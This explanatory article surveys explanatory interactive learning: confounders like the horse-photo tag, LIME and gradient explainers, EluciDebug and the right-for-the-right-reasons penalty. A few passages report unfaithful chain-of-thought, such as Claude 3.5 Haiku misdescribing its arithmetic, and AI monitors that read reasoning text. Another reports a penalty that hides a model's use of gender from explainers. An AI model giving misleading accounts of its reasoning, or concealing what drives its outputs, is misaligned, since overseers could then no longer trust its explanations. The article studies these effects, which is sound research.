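# Lessons from explanatory interactive learning for overseeing language model reasoning

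## What it means to correct a model's reasons

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a method of training machine learning models in which a model explains its answer and a person corrects the answer, the explanation, or both. Ordinary supervised training uses only the answers. People label each example, such as a photograph of a horse with "horse", and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. XIL also lets people correct a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. Researchers developed the method on small text classifiers and on images, but the problem of wrong reasons has since come up with language models, which write their reasons out in sentences.

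A well-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used to benchmark image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local features of an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two were nearly equal at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older design. The researchers then computed heat maps of the pixels that contributed most to the answer "horse". The bright areas lay on the horse and rider for the network, but mostly in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier, on a small tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag.

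Two tests confirmed the heat maps. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and the horse pictures there very often bore a copyright mark.

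The tag is a confounder, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not a proper reason for it. A classifier that uses it is right for the wrong reasons. Checking predictions against labels could not reveal the fault, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and using the tag improved accuracy on both. The training loss, which training minimizes, does not reveal the fault either. A common loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5, whichever pixels produced that probability.

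More labels of the same kind would not fix the classifier either. When a person confirms "horse" on a tagged photograph, the new example fits both the rule about horses and the rule about tags. Distinguishing the rules requires pictures that have a horse or a tag but not both, and nobody has reason to collect tagged pictures of cars before learning that the tag matters.

### Computing an explanation

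An explanation here is an account of what drove a particular output, and an explainer is a procedure that computes it from the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues used an explainer that passes the output score backwards through the model's layers and divides it among the pixels. Work on XIL has relied more on two other explainers, LIME and input gradients.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. For an image, a standard algorithm first cuts the picture into patches of similar adjoining pixels. LIME then makes a large number of copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the model's output for every copy. Finally it fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, with one weight per patch and only a handful of weights allowed to differ from zero. The fit minimises

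Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, f(z) is the model's output, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is a factor that shrinks as the copy departs from the original.

Suppose a picture has three patches, showing a horse, some sky and a tag, and the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.90. Greying out the horse lowers this to 0.85, greying out the sky to 0.88, and greying out the tag to 0.20. If the effects add up, LIME gives the patches weights of about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.70, and highlights the tag. The procedure is the same for text, with words in place of patches.

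Input gradients are more direct, but they require a differentiable model. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear formula approximates it close to a given image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels using the weights of that formula, which are the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ of the score S with respect to each pixel value xᵢ. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed gradients as explanations for classifiers in general. The sign of each gradient entry shows whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the predicted probability, and its size shows by how much.

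The gradient is much faster to compute than a LIME explanation. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain a single prediction of Google's Inception image network with LIME. This difference matters when explanations become part of training, as they did when Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a penalty on gradients to the loss in *Right for the Right Reasons*.

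Both explainers have limitations. An explanation based on the presence or absence of image patches cannot account for a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, because the tint is everywhere. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, which differs slightly from what produced the answer. In a network that played the video game Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues found larger gradients around the ball than on it, apparently because a ball in those places would have changed the output most.

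### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two, and described a system that shows why this is a problem. It highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they learn to trust answers that come with highlighted content words, yet the highlights are unrelated to what drove any of the predictions. By contrast, the horse classifier's heat map was an implausible justification for "horse" but, judging by the cut-out test, a faithful explanation of the classifier's answer.

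*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found some features that perform addition and others that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had reached the sum, its answer described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Most readers would accept that description, even though it leaves out the lookup.

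This is the central difficulty in correcting a model. A teacher who approved the account of carrying would have approved a method that the model did not use, and fixing a slip in the account might not have changed how the model did the arithmetic. Reading more carefully does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, and that faithfulness needs other tests, such as erasing the supposedly important words and checking whether the output changes. They also doubt that any explanation short enough to read can be completely faithful, because it leaves something out, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree instead of as all or nothing. That seems the right standard here too, since a correction can work if the explanation is accurate about the part that needs correcting.

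### The loop, and four questions about it

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, gave explanatory interactive learning its name and its general form. The loop has four steps:

1. Select an example, often one without a label.
2. Show the person the model's prediction and an explanation of it.
3. Obtain feedback on both.
4. Revise the model and start again.

If the prediction and explanation are both right, the person has nothing to do. If the prediction is wrong, Teso and Kersting ask the person only for the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person makes an explanation correction by marking the parts wrongly presented as relevant, which would be the tag in the horse picture. Their algorithm, CAIPI, turns these marks into altered copies of the example.

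CAIPI builds on active learning, an older technique that typically selects examples for labeling where the model is uncertain. But a classifier that relies on a confounder can be highly confident on the pictures that contain it, so a selection rule based on uncertainty may never show a person those pictures.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already run a simple version of the loop with LIME. Their classifier labeled newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist and scored 94% on held-out posts, partly by relying on words like "Posting" from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were atheist. Crowd workers with no machine learning training viewed ten posts at a time, each with ten highlighted words, and struck out the words that should not count. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and repeated the exercise twice with new workers.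 Each sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work, and the resulting classifiers did better than the original on a separate collection of web pages about Christianity and atheism.

The value of such a result depends on the answers to four questions, which apply as much to a language model as to a classifier of newsgroup posts.

In this experiment, LIME computed the explanation from the classifier's behaviour. An explainer can be inaccurate, but its output at least depends on the model in a known way. When a model writes its own explanation, the link between that explanation and the model's behaviour still has to be proved.

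The crowd workers who corrected the model needed only a general knowledge of religion, and they largely agreed with each other. About 200 words were deleted along a path. At least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these, and all of them had chosen 68. Correcting a model's reasons about a medical image or a long proof would require much more from the person.

Here the researchers corrected the model by removing the words from its input. This correction cannot fail, but it also discards the words in cases where they are informative. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) surveys the alternatives, including changing the model's weights by hand, retraining on additional examples and adding a term to the loss.

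*What independent test shows that behaviour changed?* The web pages provided this test, since the workers did not know they existed. The usual test set of newsgroup posts would have suggested that correction made the classifier worse. A version the researchers cleaned by hand scored lower than the original on those posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on the web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). A better-looking explanation would not have settled the matter either, because the correction targeted the explanation itself.

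### From highlighted words to written reasoning

The idea of teaching with reasons is older than XIL. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues asked people who were labelling film reviews as positive or negative to highlight the passages that justified each label. They called these highlights annotator rationales, and made extra training examples by deleting the highlighted passages from the reviews. The term rationale now covers any reason given for an answer, whether as highlighted input or as written sentences. In that early work, annotators explained their labels but could not see what the model had learned. In 2010 Kulesza and colleagues proposed showing people what the model had learned, under the name explanatory debugging. Teso, Alkan and colleagues count this as the first framework to use explanations in interactive learning. The email sorter EluciDebug followed in 2015. Ross and colleagues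 brought corrections into the training of neural networks in 2017, and a year later Teso and Kersting combined these ideas in a scheme meant for any classifier and any explainer. Later authors shortened its name to XIL.

Language models changed the kind of explanation available, because many of them write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm would typically calculate the third side as 13 cm, add the three lengths and answer 30 cm. Anyone can read such a passage, and no separate explainer is needed. But the passage is an output of the model, like the answer, and how it relates to the computation that produced the answer is an open question in each case.

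People and programs already depend on a model's reasoning text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that it is typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Researchers rely on this text too. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7% of them rest a central claim on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning. Human readers are not a dependable check, since studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) report that people often find a model's explanation of itself persuasive when its answer is wrong.

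## EluciDebug and the users who adjusted an email classifier

Editing an explanation changes a model only if the two are connected. EluciDebug, an experimental email sorter from 2015, connected them directly. The chart that explained the classifier displayed the classifier's own parameters, and users could reset a parameter by dragging its bar. The approach behind it, explanatory debugging, took five years to reach that form, and the earlier attempts explain much of the design.

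Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) noted in *Explanatory Debugging* that users of programs such as spam filters can mark a decision as wrong but cannot say why. They proposed that the program explain how it reached a decision and the user explain where the reasoning went wrong. Their prototype, AutoCoder, labelled segments of research transcripts with codes such as "Seeking Information" and listed the features that had most influenced each label. Users could delete any rule that seemed wrong and highlight words of their own choosing, which the program then weighted heavily.

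The researchers tested four versions of AutoCoder with 74 people, and compared classifiers trained on the corrected labels alone with classifiers that also used the corrected reasons. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of items assigned to a category that belong there) with recall (the share of items belonging to a category that the classifier finds). The corrected reasons raised F1 significantly in only one version, by 18% on average, with results ranging from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. That version also showed users how confident the program was in each label and how often it used each label. In the other three versions, many of the corrections were more harmful than helpful.

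Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, moved to email classification and gave each of about 6,000 words a bar that users could drag. Eleven pairs of students used the program for 40 minutes while talking through what they were doing, and each pair ran into 29 obstacles on average. Choosing which word to change accounted for 40% of the obstacles. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" and found a reason not to change each one. Another 28% of the obstacles involved working out how earlier changes had led to the current predictions.

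### Explainability and correctability

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out two requirements for a system of this kind, explainability and correctability. The system must accurately explain the reasons for each prediction, and the user must be able to explain corrections back to it.

The most important principles under explainability are soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the model, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the model uses. Together they are a strict form of faithfulness. A decision tree that stands in for a neural network is unsound because it describes a different model. A list of the ten most important features is incomplete if the model has 10,000. Earlier research by the same group had found that people distrusted the least sound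 explanations and understood a system best when they had the most complete ones.

Another principle, not to overwhelm the user, conflicts with giving complete explanations. EluciDebug addressed this by simplifying the model instead of shortening the explanation. The classifier began with only ten words, chosen by information gain, a measure of how well the presence of a word separates the folders. In offline tests F1 did not improve between 10 and 50 words, so the small vocabulary did not seem to hurt performance. Another option is to release the detail gradually. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who could open a detailed explanation step by step took in much more of it than people who read summaries, and reported a similar mental load. Showing all the detail at once did not reliably improve their critiques.

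A separate set of principles covers correctability. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself, so that they do not have to apply what they have learned in another part of the screen. They should also be able to undo every change and see even its small effects. EluciDebug had an unlimited undo button, marked rising and falling confidence with green and red arrows, and gave a grey background to any message whose predicted folder had just changed.

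The system should also always honour the user's feedback. The group had learned this from an earlier algorithm that blended the weight a user chose for a word with a weight of its own. Kulesza and colleagues reported in 2011 that users found this frustrating because the program seemed to disobey them.

### What happens when a user drags a bar

EluciDebug sorts messages with a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, which works from word counts. For a folder c and a message d, it computes

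P(c | d) ∝ P(c) · Π P(w | c)^f(w),

where P(c) is the share of training messages in that folder, P(w | c) is the probability of the word w in the folder, and f(w) is the number of times the word occurs in the message. The product runs over all the words the classifier knows. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other. The word probabilities come from the formula

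P(w | c) = (p(w, c) + F(w, c)) / Σ (p(x, c) + F(x, c)).

Here F(w, c) is the number of times word w occurs in the training messages of folder c, and the sum runs over all known words x. The smoothing term p(w, c), usually 1, adds imaginary occurrences. Without it, a single word that had never appeared in a folder would reduce the whole product to zero.

EluciDebug lets the user adjust the smoothing term, p. Dragging a word's bar upwards for one folder increases p, as if the word had occurred there more often. In the following example, which uses invented counts, a classifier has a four-word vocabulary and was trained on five messages about hockey and five about baseball, with every smoothing term at 1.

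| Word | Hockey count | Hockey probability | Baseball count | Baseball probability | Baseball probability after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| goal | 6 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| pitcher | 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| season | 5 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

A new message contains "Toronto" twice and "pitcher" once. The product is 0.30² × 0.05 = 0.0045 for hockey and 0.10² × 0.30 = 0.0030 for baseball. The folders are the same size, so P(c) makes no difference, and the classifier files the message under hockey with a probability of 60%. The user knows that Toronto also has a baseball team, and drags the baseball bar for "Toronto" until p rises from 1 to 6. This raises the word's probability in baseball to (6 + 1) / (9 + 16) = 0.28. The product for baseball rises to about 0.0188, and the message moves to the baseball folder with a probability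 of 81%.

The correction also affects words the user didn't adjust. The probabilities within a folder must add up to 1, so the other three words lose a fifth of their probability in baseball. A message whose only known word is "season" would drop from 65% baseball to 59%. Such effects may be one reason why the students in 2011 found it hard to trace predictions back to their changes.

A fixed smoothing term would also lose influence as the user labeled more messages, because six imaginary occurrences affect the estimate far more alongside one real occurrence than alongside a hundred. EluciDebug therefore rescales p to keep its ratio to the real count constant. If the baseball count for "Toronto" grew from 1 to 3, p would grow from 6 to 18.

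Labelling the message as baseball would also have worked, since adding its words to the baseball counts gives the message a 71% probability of baseball. But labelling a message gives every word in it equal credit, whether or not the word mattered. Kulesza and colleagues illustrate the problem with an engineer called Alice, who wants a message about hockey from her colleague Bob to go into her sports folder. If she only files it there, she has to hope that the classifier learns from the topic and not from the sender.

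In EluciDebug, the height of each bar is a probability that the classifier multiplies, not an estimate from a separate explainer. The explanation is therefore faithful by construction, and any correction to it changes the model. By contrast, striking out a word in a LIME explanation changes only the explanation until someone retrains the model without that word.

### The experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people, none of whom had more than introductory programming experience. Forty used the full program. The 37 in the control group used a version without explanations or word bars, and could only label messages. Everyone started with the same 1,185 unlabelled messages and 10 labelled ones, five each from newsgroups about hockey and baseball. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

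| Average result | Control group | EluciDebug group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 gain per action, selected words | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| F1 with all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| F1 gain per action, all words | 0.65% | 0.97% |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

On average, the EluciDebug users removed 7.4 of the ten words on the software's initial list, added 34.5 of their own and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. Each action improved their classifiers about twice as much as an action in the control group, and they finished with a higher F1, 0.85 against 0.77. They rated their version as more helpful, and their questionnaire answers showed no sign that it felt like more work. One control participant complained that he "didn't know what it was basing its predictions off of".

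To measure understanding, the researchers gave participants three short training messages and asked which topic the classifier would assign to each of twelve others, and why. A grader who did not know which group each participant was in scored only the reasons. The EluciDebug group scored 52% higher. About three quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which the EluciDebug group averaged 6.8 points out of 8 and the other group averaged 2.8. However, the EluciDebug group could see a chart of important words during the test, so some of the gap may come from reading the chart rather than from what they had learned in the previous half hour.

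Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size, the P(c) in the formula. EluciDebug explained this effect with a bar graph beside every prediction, yet its users averaged 1.8 points out of 8, and most people in both groups answered none of these questions correctly. The graph was accurate, but either it did not make the effect clear or people did not look at it.

### When correcting words beats adding labels

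The researchers also rebuilt each participant's classifier using all the words in the messages that participant had labelled. This reversed the ranking, with the control group reaching 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87.

This second analysis used only the labels and ignored the changes people had made to words. It therefore compares the control group's roughly 182 labels with the EluciDebug users' 47, so the control group's higher score is unsurprising. Two other comparisons in the same figures are more of a problem for EluciDebug. The control group's labels scored 0.77 with ten words and 0.94 with the full vocabulary, so much of the group's disadvantage in the main result came from the ten-word limit. The EluciDebug users had no such limit and ended with about 36 words. Their 47 labels, with the full vocabulary and no word corrections, also scored slightly higher (0.87) than the classifiers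 they had built from both labels and corrections (0.85).

The case for corrections is stronger when feedback is scarce. Kulesza and colleagues compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, up to 100, and the control group was never ahead, even when the classifiers used all words. That comparison is fairer than the average gain per action, which is higher for people who do less if early actions help most. Only labels affected the all-words classifiers, so the result there suggests that the messages EluciDebug users labelled were more useful. Teso and colleagues point out that EluciDebug lets users choose which messages to label, and someone who can see what the classifier relies on can probably choose better.

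Correcting words therefore seems most worthwhile when someone knows what matters but has few examples. Alice has too little mail from Bob to teach a classifier her rule through labels, and the hockey season may be over before she has enough. A new, empty folder poses the same problem. In this experiment, where labelling was quick and examples were plentiful, labels with a large vocabulary worked better. Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining the two, but warn that the word bars seemed to discourage people from labelling. Three EluciDebug users labelled nothing, while the least active control participant labelled 56 messages.

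The experiment did not test whether corrections can remove a confounder. Participants had to maximise accuracy, and all the messages came from the same two newsgroups. EluciDebug's vocabulary can include the sender's name, so a classifier could score well by recognising people who post often about hockey. The experiment in which crowd workers deleted header words from the atheism classifier used a separate set of web pages to expose that kind of fault. EluciDebug's experiment had no such test, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.94 depended on proper reasons.

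Using a simple classifier also restricted what people could tell it. In 2010, the group asked nine students how a program should label transcripts. The students talked about combinations of words more than single words, and often about whole segments or the relation between one segment and the next. People cannot express most of that by adjusting a separate bar for each word.

Kulesza and colleagues left open whether the approach would suit other models and what changes those models would need. They chose naive Bayes because it could take in feedback immediately and because a full, accurate explanation of it was still short enough to read. A neural network does not easily meet either condition. The effect of a word depends on the words around it and on many weights, so a bar could not show it as a single number. A readable chart would have to be an approximation, and dragging a bar would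 not change the network until some further procedure applied the correction. In later work on neural text classifiers, such as FIND, people switched off learned features instead of adjusting the importance of individual words.

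## How a training penalty made models ignore irrelevant inputs

Ross and colleagues used corrections to train a neural network by adding a penalty to its training loss. Someone marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and the penalty discourages the network from being sensitive to them. The method applies to any differentiable model. The researchers tested it on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

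### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

For training examples n, input values j and classes k, the loss is

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Ross and colleagues call the first term "right answers". It is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, in which yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The last term is standard and keeps the model's weights θ small.

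The middle term, "right reasons", is the new one. A is a mask, a table of zeros and ones with a row for each example and a column for each input value. A 1 means that the value should be irrelevant to the answer for that example. The derivative beside it is the input gradient of the summed log probabilities of all the classes. That sum measures how far the prediction is from an even guess across the classes. Multiplying by the mask removes the gradients of unmarked inputs, and the loss rises with the square of those that remain.

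Each example has its own row because a feature can be relevant in one example and irrelevant in another. Examples that nobody has annotated get a row of zeros and add nothing to the penalty. A mask of all ones makes the model less sensitive to every input, and Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that this can improve performance on new data. The penalty discourages the model from using masked features but doesn't delete them, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with header words. A hand-drawn mask may cover some useful pixels by mistake, but the model can still use them if they improve its answers enough.

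The penalty pushes gradients on irrelevant inputs toward zero, rather than making gradients on relevant inputs large, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant input's gradient should be. A small gradient is often correct there, since a confident model's output should hardly change when one relevant pixel changes slightly.

The weight λ₁ sets how strong the penalty is. Researchers usually try several values for such a setting and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same confounder, this method can favour a model that relies on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the right-answers and right-reasons terms are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference to accuracy. With a much larger value, the labels hardly affected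 training and the model did no better than guessing.

### One training step by hand

A two-input version of the horse classifier shows the effect. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture contains a horse and x₂ be 1 if it contains a source tag. The model computes the score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "horse" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5, so it relies mainly on the tag. The mask marks x₂ as irrelevant.

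For a picture of a horse with a tag, z is 2 and p is 0.88. The right-answers term is −log 0.88, or about 0.127. With two classes, the summed log probability is log p + log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to x₂ is (1 − 2p)w₂ = −1.14, which squares to 1.31. Setting λ₁ to 0.1 makes the right-reasons term 0.131, nearly equal to the right-answers term, as the researchers advise. The λ₂ term is small enough to leave out.

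Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The derivative of the right-answers term is −0.119 for both weights because both inputs are 1, so this term alone would increase the horse and tag weights equally. The right-reasons term adds 0.072 to the derivative for the horse weight and 0.246 for the tag weight, bringing the totals to −0.047 and 0.127. Subtracting these from the weights, with a step size of 1, gives the last row of this table.

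| | Horse weight | Tag weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| After a step with labels only | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| After a step with the penalty | 0.55 | 1.37 |

Further steps move the tag weight towards zero, where the penalty disappears, while the horse weight keeps growing. The penalty also slows that growth, because the factor (1 − 2p) shrinks as the model becomes less certain. Lower confidence alone therefore reduces the penalty slightly.

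### Two rules that fit equally well

To test whether the penalty could change which rule a network learns, Ross and colleagues created five-by-five-pixel images in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels are all the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row are all different. In class 2, neither is true. Either rule alone is enough to classify every image correctly, but the network learned the corner rule each time the researchers retrained it from new random weights.

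Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network learn the top-row rule instead. This took masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. The difference makes sense because a random batch of 256 from about 20,000 images would contain, on average, less than one of those 50. Across a wide range of settings, the network used a mixture of the two rules, so a correction that is too weak or covers too few examples can leave part of the old rule in place.

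Masks could also reduce the number of training images needed. When every pixel except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But that mask ruled out 21 of the 25 pixels and left the corner rule, which the network tended to learn anyway. Marking only the corners as irrelevant, which left the top-row rule, made accuracy worse until the training set was large enough. The researchers suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

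### Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer

Decoy MNIST applies the same idea to a familiar task. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers' network scored 98% on it in training and 96% on the test set. For the decoy version, they added a four-by-four-pixel grey square to a random corner of each image. In training, the shade of the square was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 3 always came with shade 180 and a 7 with shade 80. In the test images, the shades were random.

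The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test set. In one test image, it mistook a 7 for a 3 because of the square. Both LIME and the input gradients revealed the cause. The researchers then retrained the network with a mask over the squares, and test accuracy rose to the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST. The random shades made the squares useless as a clue, so this result is evidence that the network's behaviour had changed.

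Each of the 100 rows in the second dataset, Iris-Cancer, combines four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset, and both sets of measurements predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data over 350 random splits, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. After they trained it with the flower measurements marked as irrelevant, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

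LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer data, although the fall in accuracy showed that the flower measurements mattered. A person correcting LIME's explanation would therefore have found no flower measurement to mark as irrelevant. The gradients did show that the model relied on the flower measurements.

On the researchers' laptop, explaining one Decoy MNIST image took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with gradients. At those speeds, explaining all 60,000 MNIST training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and less than three seconds with gradients, and training passes through the images many times.

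These experiments covered only part of the interactive loop. The researchers had planted the confounders themselves, so they knew where to put the masks, and no outside user had to spot a fault in an explanation. They left adding a person to the loop for future work.

### Finding other explanations

A mask is no use if nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant. For that situation Ross and colleagues proposed a method called find-another-explanation, which trains a series of models that are accurate for different reasons:

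1. Train a model with an empty mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set, and mark the inputs with the largest ones. The researchers often used a cutoff of 0.67 times the largest gradient, which typically marked 2–5% of the entries.
3. Train a second model with this mask, so that it has to rely on something else.
4. Add the second model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

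An expert can then inspect the models and choose the one with the best reasons. This is easier than writing a mask, since people may recognise a bad reason they would not have thought to list. The number of accurate models also roughly indicates how many different rules fit the data.

On the toy colour images, the first model used the corner rule, the second used the top-row rule, and the third learned neither. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy without any information about the squares, although in some cases the models had begun to use the squares again by the last repetition. On Iris-Cancer, later models did worse in training but better on test data without the flower measurements. The results were less clear for the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where the important words changed but test accuracy was unstable.

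The method can fail if the first model uses all the useful inputs. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives an example with two input values, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either value is enough to separate the classes, but the first network typically uses both. Its gradients are large for both values, so the mask covers both and leaves the second network nothing different to learn. Ross instead trains the two networks together and penalises them when their gradients point in similar directions. Each network then learns to use a different value.

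### Does changing the explanation change the behaviour?

Ross and colleagues reason that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, making the explanation fit expert knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. The approach depends on this premise, because training could improve an unfaithful explanation without changing the behaviour.

They argue that input gradients meet the condition because gradients directly describe the model's decision boundary, the line or surface where the predicted class changes. The gradient is perpendicular to that boundary. They therefore call gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", which is not guaranteed for reasons a model writes in sentences.

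The researchers also acknowledge that a gradient is only a linear approximation and can be zero far from the decision boundary, even for an input that matters. They add that both the explanation and the mask are hard to work with when individual inputs mean little to people, as with pixels or the numbers that represent a word.

The last problem is serious when a confounder is spread across many inputs. A mask can cover a tag in the corner of a picture, but it cannot separate the picture's brightness from the objects in it. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), which is about software that grades spoken English, likewise notes that the penalty works only when the confounder is an explicit input to the model.

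One response is to apply the penalty to a more meaningful representation of the input. Ross tried this with pictures of white squares in which the size of the square and the brightness of the background both predicted the label. A separate network first encoded each picture with separate values for size and brightness. Ross then trained two classifiers together to have different gradients on those values, and one learned to use size while the other learned to use brightness. Each was nearly perfect when only its own feature predicted the label and no better than chance when only the other feature did, whereas an ordinary network scored about 75% in both tests. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) also penalises sensitivity to confounders in an encoded version of the input.

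Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) challenged the premise more directly in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, using a very similar penalty to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. They continued training existing classifiers with a penalty on the gradient for one feature, such as gender. In Adult, a dataset of personal records, gender had ranked among the five most important features by gradient for about 1,985 people in the training data. After the extra training, it did so for almost nobody. Gender also fell in the rankings of five other explainers, including LIME, while test accuracy dropped by only 2.7 percentage points.

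But the models still appeared to use the feature. Across the datasets, they were more accurate than models trained with that feature held constant, which could not have learned anything from it. This can happen because a gradient only measures the effect of small changes to an input. If the data record gender as 0 or 1, a model's output can be flat around 0, flat around 1 and steep in between. The gradient is then close to zero for every person in the data, yet switching the value from 0 to 1 changes the prediction.

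*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness when the aim was to remove a confounder. Lowering the tag's weight in the two-input horse classifier affects every picture, but a deep network can become insensitive to an irrelevant input at the training examples and remain sensitive to it elsewhere. The paper shows this with a small network on two-dimensional data and proves a similar result for a family of smooth functions. Unless the model is very smooth overall, its output can still change when the irrelevant input changes by a larger amount, even if the gradients for that input are zero at the training points. Making the model that smooth can reduce its accuracy.

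They compared the penalty with a method that alters the masked part of each training image. One version searches for the alteration that most harms the prediction and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. Their version of Decoy MNIST was harder than the original, with a decoy that filled half the image and could be on either side.

| Training method | Test accuracy on the harder Decoy MNIST |
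|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% |
| Harmful alterations | 67.6% |
| Both | 96.9% |

The penalty changed behaviour here, but it did not remove the confounder's influence. It was also tested on photographs of skin lesions, where about half the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch. The penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. In a clinic, missing that many more cancers could be worse than the original fault. Combining the two methods gave 69.6% and 70.4% respectively.

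The premise therefore holds only as far as the explanation is accurate about the changes that matter. The gradients were accurate enough for the correction to work on the small grey squares, as the test with random shades confirmed. Ross and colleagues chose gradients partly to avoid altering inputs, which requires deciding how to alter each kind of data. Heo and colleagues' results suggest that this extra work is often worthwhile.

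## CAIPI, from decoy images to diseased leaves

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) sets out CAIPI, a method that corrects a classifier by adding altered copies of examples to its training set. CAIPI needs no gradients, so it also works with models such as decision trees. It also includes a person in the loop, which Ross and colleagues had left for later. Its explanations come from LIME, so it is named after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes.

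### The algorithm line by line

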